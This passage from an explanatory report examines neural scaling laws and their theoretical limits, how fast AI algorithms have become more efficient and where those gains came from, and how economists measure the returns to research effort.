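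If the theory is roughly right, improvement from a fixed body of text ends at the rarest skill with enough examples. Suppose a skill appears once in a trillion tokens and a model needs a thousand examples of it. The model would need 10¹⁵ tokens, ten times the supply imagined in the previous section. Training on the same text again would not help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) states that repeated passes "do not create new rare skills". A developer could still write or generate examples of that skill, which would raise its frequency in the training data and so change the curve.

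### A power law that ends

In both of these theories the power law can continue indefinitely if the data are rich enough. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, built a mathematical model in which it must stop. They generate artificial data from a finite number of hidden features, K, whose importance falls as a power law. A simplified network then learns from these data, and each additional parameter or example lets it capture roughly one more feature. While N and D are both smaller than K, and the training is suitably tuned, the loss is proportional to

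(1/N + 1/D)^c − (1/K)^c

where c is the scaling exponent. When N and D are far below K, the last term hardly matters and the loss follows an ordinary power law. Once both exceed K, the network has captured every feature and the loss drops to zero. The power law therefore ends in a sudden success rather than a plateau. If the training answers contain random errors, the loss does not vanish at that point, and the network needs still more data to average the errors out.

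Maloney and colleagues argue that the scaling of existing language models showed no sign of a finite K, and they suggest looking for one by fitting their formula to larger models. With an exponent of 0.35, close to Chinchilla's, the loss would be about 16% below a pure power law when N and D were a hundredth of K, and 35% below it at a tenth. This would be hard to detect because the correction only subtracts a constant. A fit that estimates the irreducible loss freely, as the Chinchilla fits do, would include that constant in its estimate and so put the floor too low. If language behaved like this model, loss would stop falling at a finite size, with a value somewhat above the fitted E.

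We have little reason to expect language models to behave exactly like this. The network in the calculation cannot learn new features and only adjusts the weights on random combinations of existing ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that theories of networks without feature learning often overestimate how much data a real network needs. A limit calculated from such a theory may therefore be too pessimistic.

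### Calculating the exponent from language

A theory would be more useful if researchers could calculate a scaling exponent before training a series of models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to be the first to do this for modern language models and real text. They calculate the exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. The first presumably determines how far back a model can find usable patterns with a given amount of data, and the second determines how much those patterns improve its predictions.

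Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the data exponents of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models trained on two text collections, TinyStories and WikiText. This is a harder test than the earlier theories passed. But the formula covers only the case where data is the scarce resource, and both collections are tiny compared with a leading model's training data.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar argument, starting from Zipf's law, the observation that word frequencies follow a power law. Under suitable assumptions, this implies that vocabulary grows as a power of text length. The information in the text then grows as a power of its length too, and loss falls as a power law. The derivation does not explain why the information in human language grows this way.

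Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict random walks on graphs (points joined by links). The loss followed a scaling law even when the data contained no power law. They also trained models on text from progressively simpler language models, and the exponents changed steadily with the complexity of the text. At least part of the explanation must therefore lie in how networks learn, so a theory based only on the data may predict the right exponent without fully explaining it.

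### Better data can beat the power law

A power law in the amount of data suggests that most additional examples are redundant. Reducing a classifier's error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, although a few well-chosen examples might achieve the same reduction. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied how much a developer could gain from data pruning, which means ranking the training examples and discarding the less useful ones.

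The analysis began with a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. Points far from the boundary are easy to classify, while points close to it are hard and show more precisely where it lies. The training set should keep the easy examples when data are scarce, because the perceptron must first learn roughly where the boundary is, and the hard ones when data are plentiful.

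If a developer always keeps the same fraction of the examples, such as the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the usual power law, with the same exponent. To avoid this, the developer has to keep a smaller and smaller fraction as the collection grows. The error can then fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, because each one continues to add new information.

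This works only if the ranking is almost perfect. Sorscher and colleagues measure ranking errors by the angle between the true boundary and the one used to rank the examples. At an angle of 10 degrees, pruning a large collection below about 24% of its original size brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, that limit rises to 46%. Pruning therefore reduces the amount of data by a factor of about four at 10 degrees and about two at 20 degrees, and error then follows the power law again.

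In experiments on three image datasets, Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. On ImageNet, the largest, they could discard 20% of the images without losing accuracy. A classifier already trained on other images did as well when trained further on a tenth of one small dataset as on all of it. But most existing ranking methods performed poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this type cannot beat the power law, because they fail when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, and an exponential gain requires keeping much smaller fractions.

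Even perfect pruning would mainly save compute. The exponential curve counts only the examples that the developer trains on, and finding enough useful ones requires an ever larger collection to choose from. Pruning can't add information to that collection, so it would do little about a shortage of text. But a developer who could generate new examples at the right level of difficulty would avoid the problem.

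### Why an exponent is not a limit

Sorscher and colleagues' result shows that an exponent belongs to a particular combination of data and methods. An exponent measured by adding randomly drawn examples does not limit what a developer can achieve by choosing examples well. Changing the learning algorithm can also improve the exponent. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) cites several algorithms designed for data with a power-law structure that provably do this, at least in simplified settings. Bahri and colleagues found that networks that learn their own features scale noticeably better than networks with random ones.

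Some exponents are nevertheless hard to change. Sharma and Kaplan point out that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, have similar exponents over a wide range of sizes, so replacing one with the other mostly shifted the curve. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments, merging the categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it substantially. The data seem to affect the exponent more than the architecture or the exact task does.

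Raising the exponent helps much more than shifting the curve. It is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that the saving in compute grows with the size of the training run. A method that halves the compute needed at every size doubles effective compute once. Suppose instead that a method raises the combined compute exponent from 0.178, the value from the Chinchilla refit, to 0.2, starting from the same loss. After compute has grown a thousandfold, the old method would need about 2.3 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. After a millionfold increase, it would need 5.5 times as much.

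A better exponent would still not lower the irreducible loss, and none of these theories gives its value for natural language. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) finds that actual compute requirements grow faster than the known theoretical minimum. This gap may leave a lot of room for better methods, but nobody has shown that a practical method can reach the minimum.

### Does the depth of theory bound progress?

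The amount of improvement left may also depend on how deep the theory of deep learning is, meaning how many successive insights separate current methods from the best possible ones. This idea has two readings with opposite implications.

A few principles may determine the best methods. If so, researchers, especially with AI to help them, would find them fairly soon, and further work would yield only small savings. Different architectures have similar scaling exponents, and Simon and colleagues find a growing number of regularities across networks as developers have settled on similar practices. Both findings support this view. However, developers also copy one another, so their agreement on one family of methods is weak evidence that no better family exists.

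Alternatively, the insights may form a long chain in which each depends on the one before. Gains could then continue for decades, but a sudden burst of progress would be less likely because researchers would have to make the discoveries in order. If 20 discoveries remained and each took six months once the previous one was available, the series would take ten years. A laboratory with ten times as many researchers could not work on all 20 at once, so it could finish sooner only by speeding up the individual steps.

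Communication theory is the best-known example of a field that learned its limit in advance. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which anyone can send information through it with as few errors as they like. For a standard radio channel,

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

The theorem guarantees that codes close to this limit exist, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. A basic system without error correction needs an energy per bit of about 9.6 decibels relative to the noise to get all but one in 100,000 bits right. A code that sends two bits for each bit of the message could in principle manage with 0 decibels, about a ninth of the energy. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced turbo codes, which came within 0.7 decibels of the limit, or about 17% more energy than the minimum. By 2001 Sae-Young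 Chung and colleagues had come within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%, using very long blocks of data.

A single theorem therefore showed where progress would end, and better codes for this channel can now gain almost nothing. That fits the view that a few principles are enough. But engineers needed 45 years to get close. Chung and colleagues used a type of code that Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s, which most engineers ignored for decades because the computers of the time could not decode it practically. Turbo codes worked before anyone could fully explain why. After codes approached capacity, engineers kept improving communication by raising the capacity itself with wider bands and multiple antennas.

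Deep learning has no equivalent of Shannon's formula, which lets an engineer calculate a channel's maximum data rate from its bandwidth, signal and noise. Calculating the lowest possible error in predicting text would require the true probabilities of all the text that people might write, which no one knows. Even if that error were known, it would not directly show how well an AI system could do research or run a company.

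### Small experiments that predict large ones

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is the clearest case of theory improving how developers train large models. Before training, a developer must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a much wider one. Each unit in a wide layer adds up more contributions, so the same change to every parameter has a larger total effect. Trying many settings on a large model would be extremely expensive.

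muP adjusts the initial parameters and the learning rate of each layer according to its width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any size. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a hidden layer that is 16 times wider gets a sixteenth of the learning rate. The best basic setting then stays nearly constant, and the developer can find it on a small model.

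Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied the same settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The larger model beat the published scores for a GPT-3 of that size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. In another test, they applied settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one with 350 million.

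muP seems to have come from a series of results rather than a single principle. As Simon and colleagues tell it, theorists first studied infinitely wide networks at the start of training, then during it. They found that, with the usual scaling, these networks' internal features hardly change during training, so they can't be a good model of real deep learning. In 2018 several groups solved this for shallow networks by scaling the output by 1/width instead of 1/√width. Others extended the idea to deeper networks in 2020 and 2021, which led to muP. Theorists are now working on very deep networks, where two ways of scaling the layers lead to different results, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

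muP mostly saves the cost of searching for good settings. Barkeshli and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it may also get more out of each parameter, but it does not reveal a ceiling or predict how low the loss can go. Its main effect on the pace of research is probably indirect. A theory that makes cheap experiments reliable lets researchers test more ideas with the same chips.

### Progress without theory

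A third view is that theory hardly affects the pace of progress. Researchers try many changes, keep the ones that work and explain them later, if ever. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, acknowledge that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. The Chinchilla law is an example, as Hoffmann and colleagues corrected earlier advice on model size by running more experiments rather than by proving anything. If this view is right, progress is limited by how many experiments researchers can run and how many useful ideas they have yet to try, rather than by the depth of theory.

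Simon and colleagues expect this to change. They argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, like the branches of physics that describe gases without following every molecule. Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, empirical regularities such as scaling laws, theories of training settings such as muP, and behaviour that different networks share. They also point out that researchers can record every parameter and repeat every experiment, which few other sciences allow.

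Sceptics have reasonable grounds to doubt that theory can predict where improvement ends. *Foundational Challenges* (2024) described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood and counted at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning is hard to explain because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden, and that a theory can predict overall behaviour without describing every detail. They concede that real data have so far "defied simple characterization". This is a serious problem for calculating a ceiling, because every explanation of the scaling exponents depends partly on the structure of the data.

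Of the three views, trial and error best describes how developers have found most of their methods so far, while the development of muP suggests that theory advances in a chain. The view that a few principles will soon exhaust the possible gains has the least support, although it would be hard to rule out before someone found those principles. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem, and Cagnetta and colleagues have taken only a first step towards solving it, by succeeding on small collections of text.

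## How fast have algorithms improved, and where did the gains come from?

Developers found most of their methods by trial and error, so researchers have had to measure afterwards how much those methods helped. Some retrain old and new models to the same score and compare the compute used. Others fit a formula to many published models, remove innovations from a model to see how much worse it performs (an ablation experiment), or track the price of a fixed capability after adjusting for cheaper chips. Their estimates of the yearly improvement range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, mostly because the studies count different things as progress.

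### Training to a fixed score

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, gave an early measurement of algorithmic progress. They used AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as their benchmark. Their version of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. They trained later open-source models and recorded how much compute each used to first reach that accuracy.

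By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. It made 1/22 as many passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

The figure of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. If the target is hard, an old model might need almost unlimited compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly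 all the progress.

### Fitting a formula to published models

Retraining large language models is expensive, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* relied mainly on published results. The researchers analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. They extended the Chinchilla law by treating better methods as if they made the model and its training data larger every year. In the notation used earlier,

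L = E + P/(N × g^t)^a + Q/(D × h^t)^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the factors by which parameter and data efficiency improve each year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h each year. In the researchers' preferred fit, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

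The factor of 22,000 quoted earlier for 2014 to 2023 comes from compounding a rate like this one. The researchers did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They attributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement in performance to better methods, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

It is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods with a fit of this kind, because both improved at the same time. The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula could not be used to distinguish the two advantages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

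The preferred fit also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted the data almost as well, so the data could not show whether savings depend on scale, a question that later proved very important.

### Newer models and faster estimates

Estimates that include newer models tend to be higher. Ho and colleagues measured how capability rose with compute in the Llama models, used that slope to estimate how much of the progress across many benchmarks could be due to compute, and attributed the rest to better methods. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Better methods contributed about 0.3 of those units, as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have added.

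The sixfold figure depends heavily on how steeply capability rises with compute, which is estimated from the Llama models. The steeper the slope, the less of the improvement is attributed to better methods. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives a gain of fourfold a year, while the shallower slope from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 result less. Including statistical uncertainty, their estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

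*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher figure still, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a capability index, it took the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, while an average weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60-fold.

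These are estimates of catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to repeat what another developer has already achieved. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

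MIRI's estimate also includes reasoning training, which improves scores partly by making models use more compute at run time. Any estimate based on benchmarks will be too high if developers have become better at preparing models for the tests.

### Prices net of cheaper hardware

The price of running a model gives a separate measure of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks to estimate how quickly the cost of a given score fell. Among the models that offered the best value when they were released, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

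These declines also reflect competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so profit margins should be thin. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. They divided these declines by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold to better algorithms.

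The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Its source reports that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a 30% fall in cost. With a factor of 1.3, the algorithmic gains would be 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. The 90% interval, from 0.43 to 1.70, is also compatible with modest progress. They suggest that many developers were optimising for speed or other abilities rather than for low cost on this test. Prices also fell 31-fold a year in the top range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the bottom range.

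Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger or reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement among best-value models was associated with higher spending per test.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the price study agrees closely with two other estimates, the halving time of about 8 months from published models and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the fit to published models measures the compute needed for training, while prices reflect the cost of running a finished model. A developer can lower the running cost by using more compute in training.

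| Study | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Benchmark score, net of hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2–3.3× | 1.4–7.9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
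| MIRI | Level on a capability index | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | None |

In Epoch AI's survey of the evidence, the error bars on estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses that progress across all training, including reinforcement learning, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold. Progress of several-fold a year seems likely, but the data don't support a more precise estimate.

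### Taking a modern model apart

Algorithmic progress of several-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little some model designs have changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet both are transformers and differ in only a limited number of ways.

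In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced the gains. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation inside each unit of the network, saved a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order saved a factor of 1.44, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. The largest savings came from two changes. AdamW, a training algorithm, was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler one, and moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range saved a factor of 1.87.

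The savings also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made since the first transformers, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, much less than the 3.55-fold loss implied by the individual results. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured saving was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7-fold. Reversing one change in a modern model may overstate how much it helped historically, because the rest of the model has been designed to work with it.

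Some innovations were too difficult to test at this size, so they took estimates from other research. The estimated gains were about twofold from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), threefold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. These brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still around 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

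### A saving that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the missing gains appear only in larger models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. They estimated the irreducible loss at 1.9. With the original type of transformer, the results were:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

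Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

To find the transformer's advantage at any scale, we can set the two losses equal and calculate the compute, X, that an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C:

X/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

The final exponent is about 0.33, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Saving |
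|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5× |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

A researcher comparing the two at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a useful but unremarkable improvement. At 10²² FLOP, the same invention, unchanged, would give a gain 200 times as large.

Switching from the older scaling advice to Chinchilla's also saves more compute at larger scales, but for a different reason. Under the older advice, the imbalance between model size and data worsened as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a saving of about 1.8-fold at 10²¹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³. The formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and assumes developers followed each piece of advice at the time.

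At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total as follows:

- The change from LSTMs to transformers scaled by the older advice saved a factor of 352.
- Rebalancing model size and data, as Chinchilla did, saved a further 3.7.
- All the innovations whose savings do not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts, saved 2.6.

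These factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The product is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisation and many small innovations could explain the gap, or the exponents could be wrong.

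### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The reconstruction relies on extending the fitted curves far beyond the tested range. The largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so only the first row of the table lies within the tested range for both model types. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and a modern transformer by 25%, a change of less than 0.007, while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP to their measured values. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The wider range is less informative because the changed curves no longer fit the experimental results. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted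 for most of the total in every case.

The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is only about 0.001, but the choice of training settings could cause a larger error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so large LSTMs might perform better than the curve predicts if trained with better settings. In that case, the result would overstate the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts, so using short sequences could understate that advantage.

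Other estimates give the extrapolation mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that puts the transformer's advantage at 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their own curves give about 40-fold if that figure is the LSTM's compute and 130-fold if it is the transformer's. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted data from published models and estimated an advantage of only 7.2-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 46-fold. That fit may have missed an advantage that grows with scale, because it assumed mostly scale-independent progress and few developers ever trained very large LSTMs. Training much larger LSTMs would help settle the disagreement.

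The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Transformers had a higher exponent than LSTMs in the tested range, as earlier researchers had found for speech. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer, or replacing AdamW with a simpler optimizer, hardly changed the exponent.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

If a saving grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, increasing its compute 4.1-fold each time, the historical rate for notable models. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

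Both measurements are correct. The first shows how impractical it would be to reach today's performance with an LSTM, and the second shows whether current methods are improving. Forecasting progress requires the second, but historical studies often measure something closer to the first. Part of the trend they attribute to time may therefore be an effect of growing compute.

Because gains from algorithms depend on scale, developers with large compute budgets benefited much more from the same innovations, according to Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain from algorithms of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would provide in ten years.

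*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let small models do what once required much larger ones, and that progress at the frontier has depended mainly on more compute. This looks like the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found, but both results can hold because a small developer can benefit from better data and distillation, which their study did not test. Mertens and colleagues also attribute the efficiency gains about equally to advances that all developers share and to techniques that individual companies keep to themselves. Studies that assume everyone has the same methods at a given date miss the gains from private techniques.

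### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

The reconstruction implies that algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP from 2012 to 2023, the same inventions would have given them the 20-fold gain instead of a 3,360-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. They might also have found fewer inventions, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment.

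A freeze at today's scale would be less restrictive. Developers would keep their existing savings and could immediately get whatever a new method saves at that scale. If a new architecture improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, a developer at 10²² FLOP could still gain a factor of around a thousand in efficiency. That saving would then stop growing, and further progress would require another invention.

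Better data could also keep efficiency rising. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected and artificially generated text, often aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. The reconstruction leaves out these gains and stops in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning. One estimate they cite equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

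Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved during a year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent savings cannot easily explain this, because they increase only when compute does. Better data is a more plausible explanation, but researchers have not yet measured its contribution in experiments at the scale of leading models.

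## How are the returns to research effort measured?

To measure the returns to research, we compare how fast software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Threefold yearly growth in efficiency would be more impressive in a field with a fixed number of researchers than in one that tripled its staff every year. Economists developed a way to make this comparison for technologies such as computer chips and crops, and AI researchers have used it to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI systems did all the research, r would have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating on its own, and published estimates fall on both sides of that value.

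### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the common assumption in economics that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. They divided each technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. If a crop's yield grows 2% a year with 100 researchers, and decades later still grows 2% a year but with 200, research productivity has halved. Since their data were mostly on spending, they estimated how many researchers the money could hire by dividing it by the average pay of highly educated workers.

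The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold, while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

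Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in almost every area they studied. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from an economics centre in Washington, objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. At one doubling every two years, chip density rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971. Research has therefore become harder only if progress is measured in percentage rather than absolute gains.

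Comparing doublings of output with doublings of research effort is more informative. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period and research effort about four times, so r was roughly 5. For the US economy, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives an r of only 0.32 from the later, published version of the study, and 0.25 from its own replication. Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, but a doubling of effort produced about 16 times as many doublings in chips as in the wider economy. We therefore can't tell whether r is above or below 1 just from evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

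### The research equation

The standard equation comes from Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Moore's law study, who introduced it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For AI software, it is

dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the software level, dS/dt is how fast it rises, and R is the research input at that moment, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ converts research into progress.

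The duplication parameter, λ, accounts for simultaneous researchers repeating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists don't agree on a value and partly because the paper's wage adjustment already gives less weight to less talented researchers.

The idea difficulty, β, describes how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the percentage growth rate:

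(dS/dt) / S = δ × R^λ / S^β

If β is zero, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate, so a team of constant size keeps software growing at a constant percentage rate forever. The evidence on chips and crops contradicts this assumption. If β is 0.5, the same team's growth rate halves each time the software level rises fourfold.

Now suppose that software grows at a steady percentage rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so R^λ and S^β must grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and S^β grows at β times the growth rate of S. Therefore

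λ × growth of R = β × growth of S

r = λ/β = growth of S / growth of R

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so a threefold yearly gain is ln 3, or about 1.10. The value of r depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so a field with no duplication (λ = 1) and a β of 0.5 has the same r, 2, as a field with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25.

The equation also shows why r relates software to cumulative research. When λ is 1, each unit of research raises S^β by the same amount, so S^β eventually becomes roughly proportional to cumulative research. Doubling cumulative research then produces 1/β doublings of S. For other values of λ, it produces λ/β doublings if research has been growing steadily.

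### Turning growth rates into returns

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Suppose research input grows 2.3-fold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's staff grew between 2022 and 2025, and software efficiency triples every year. Then r is ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, r is about 2.8. Both efficiency growth rates are within the range that researchers have estimated for AI, so the estimate of r depends on which one is used.

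| Yearly gain in software | r if research grows 1.5-fold a year | r if research grows 2.3-fold | r if research grows 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 6× | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With this method, r is above 1 whenever software grows faster than the research input. The 95% interval for language models' software progress up to 2023 is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. If research input grew 2.3-fold a year, that uncertainty alone would allow any r from 0.7 to 2.2.

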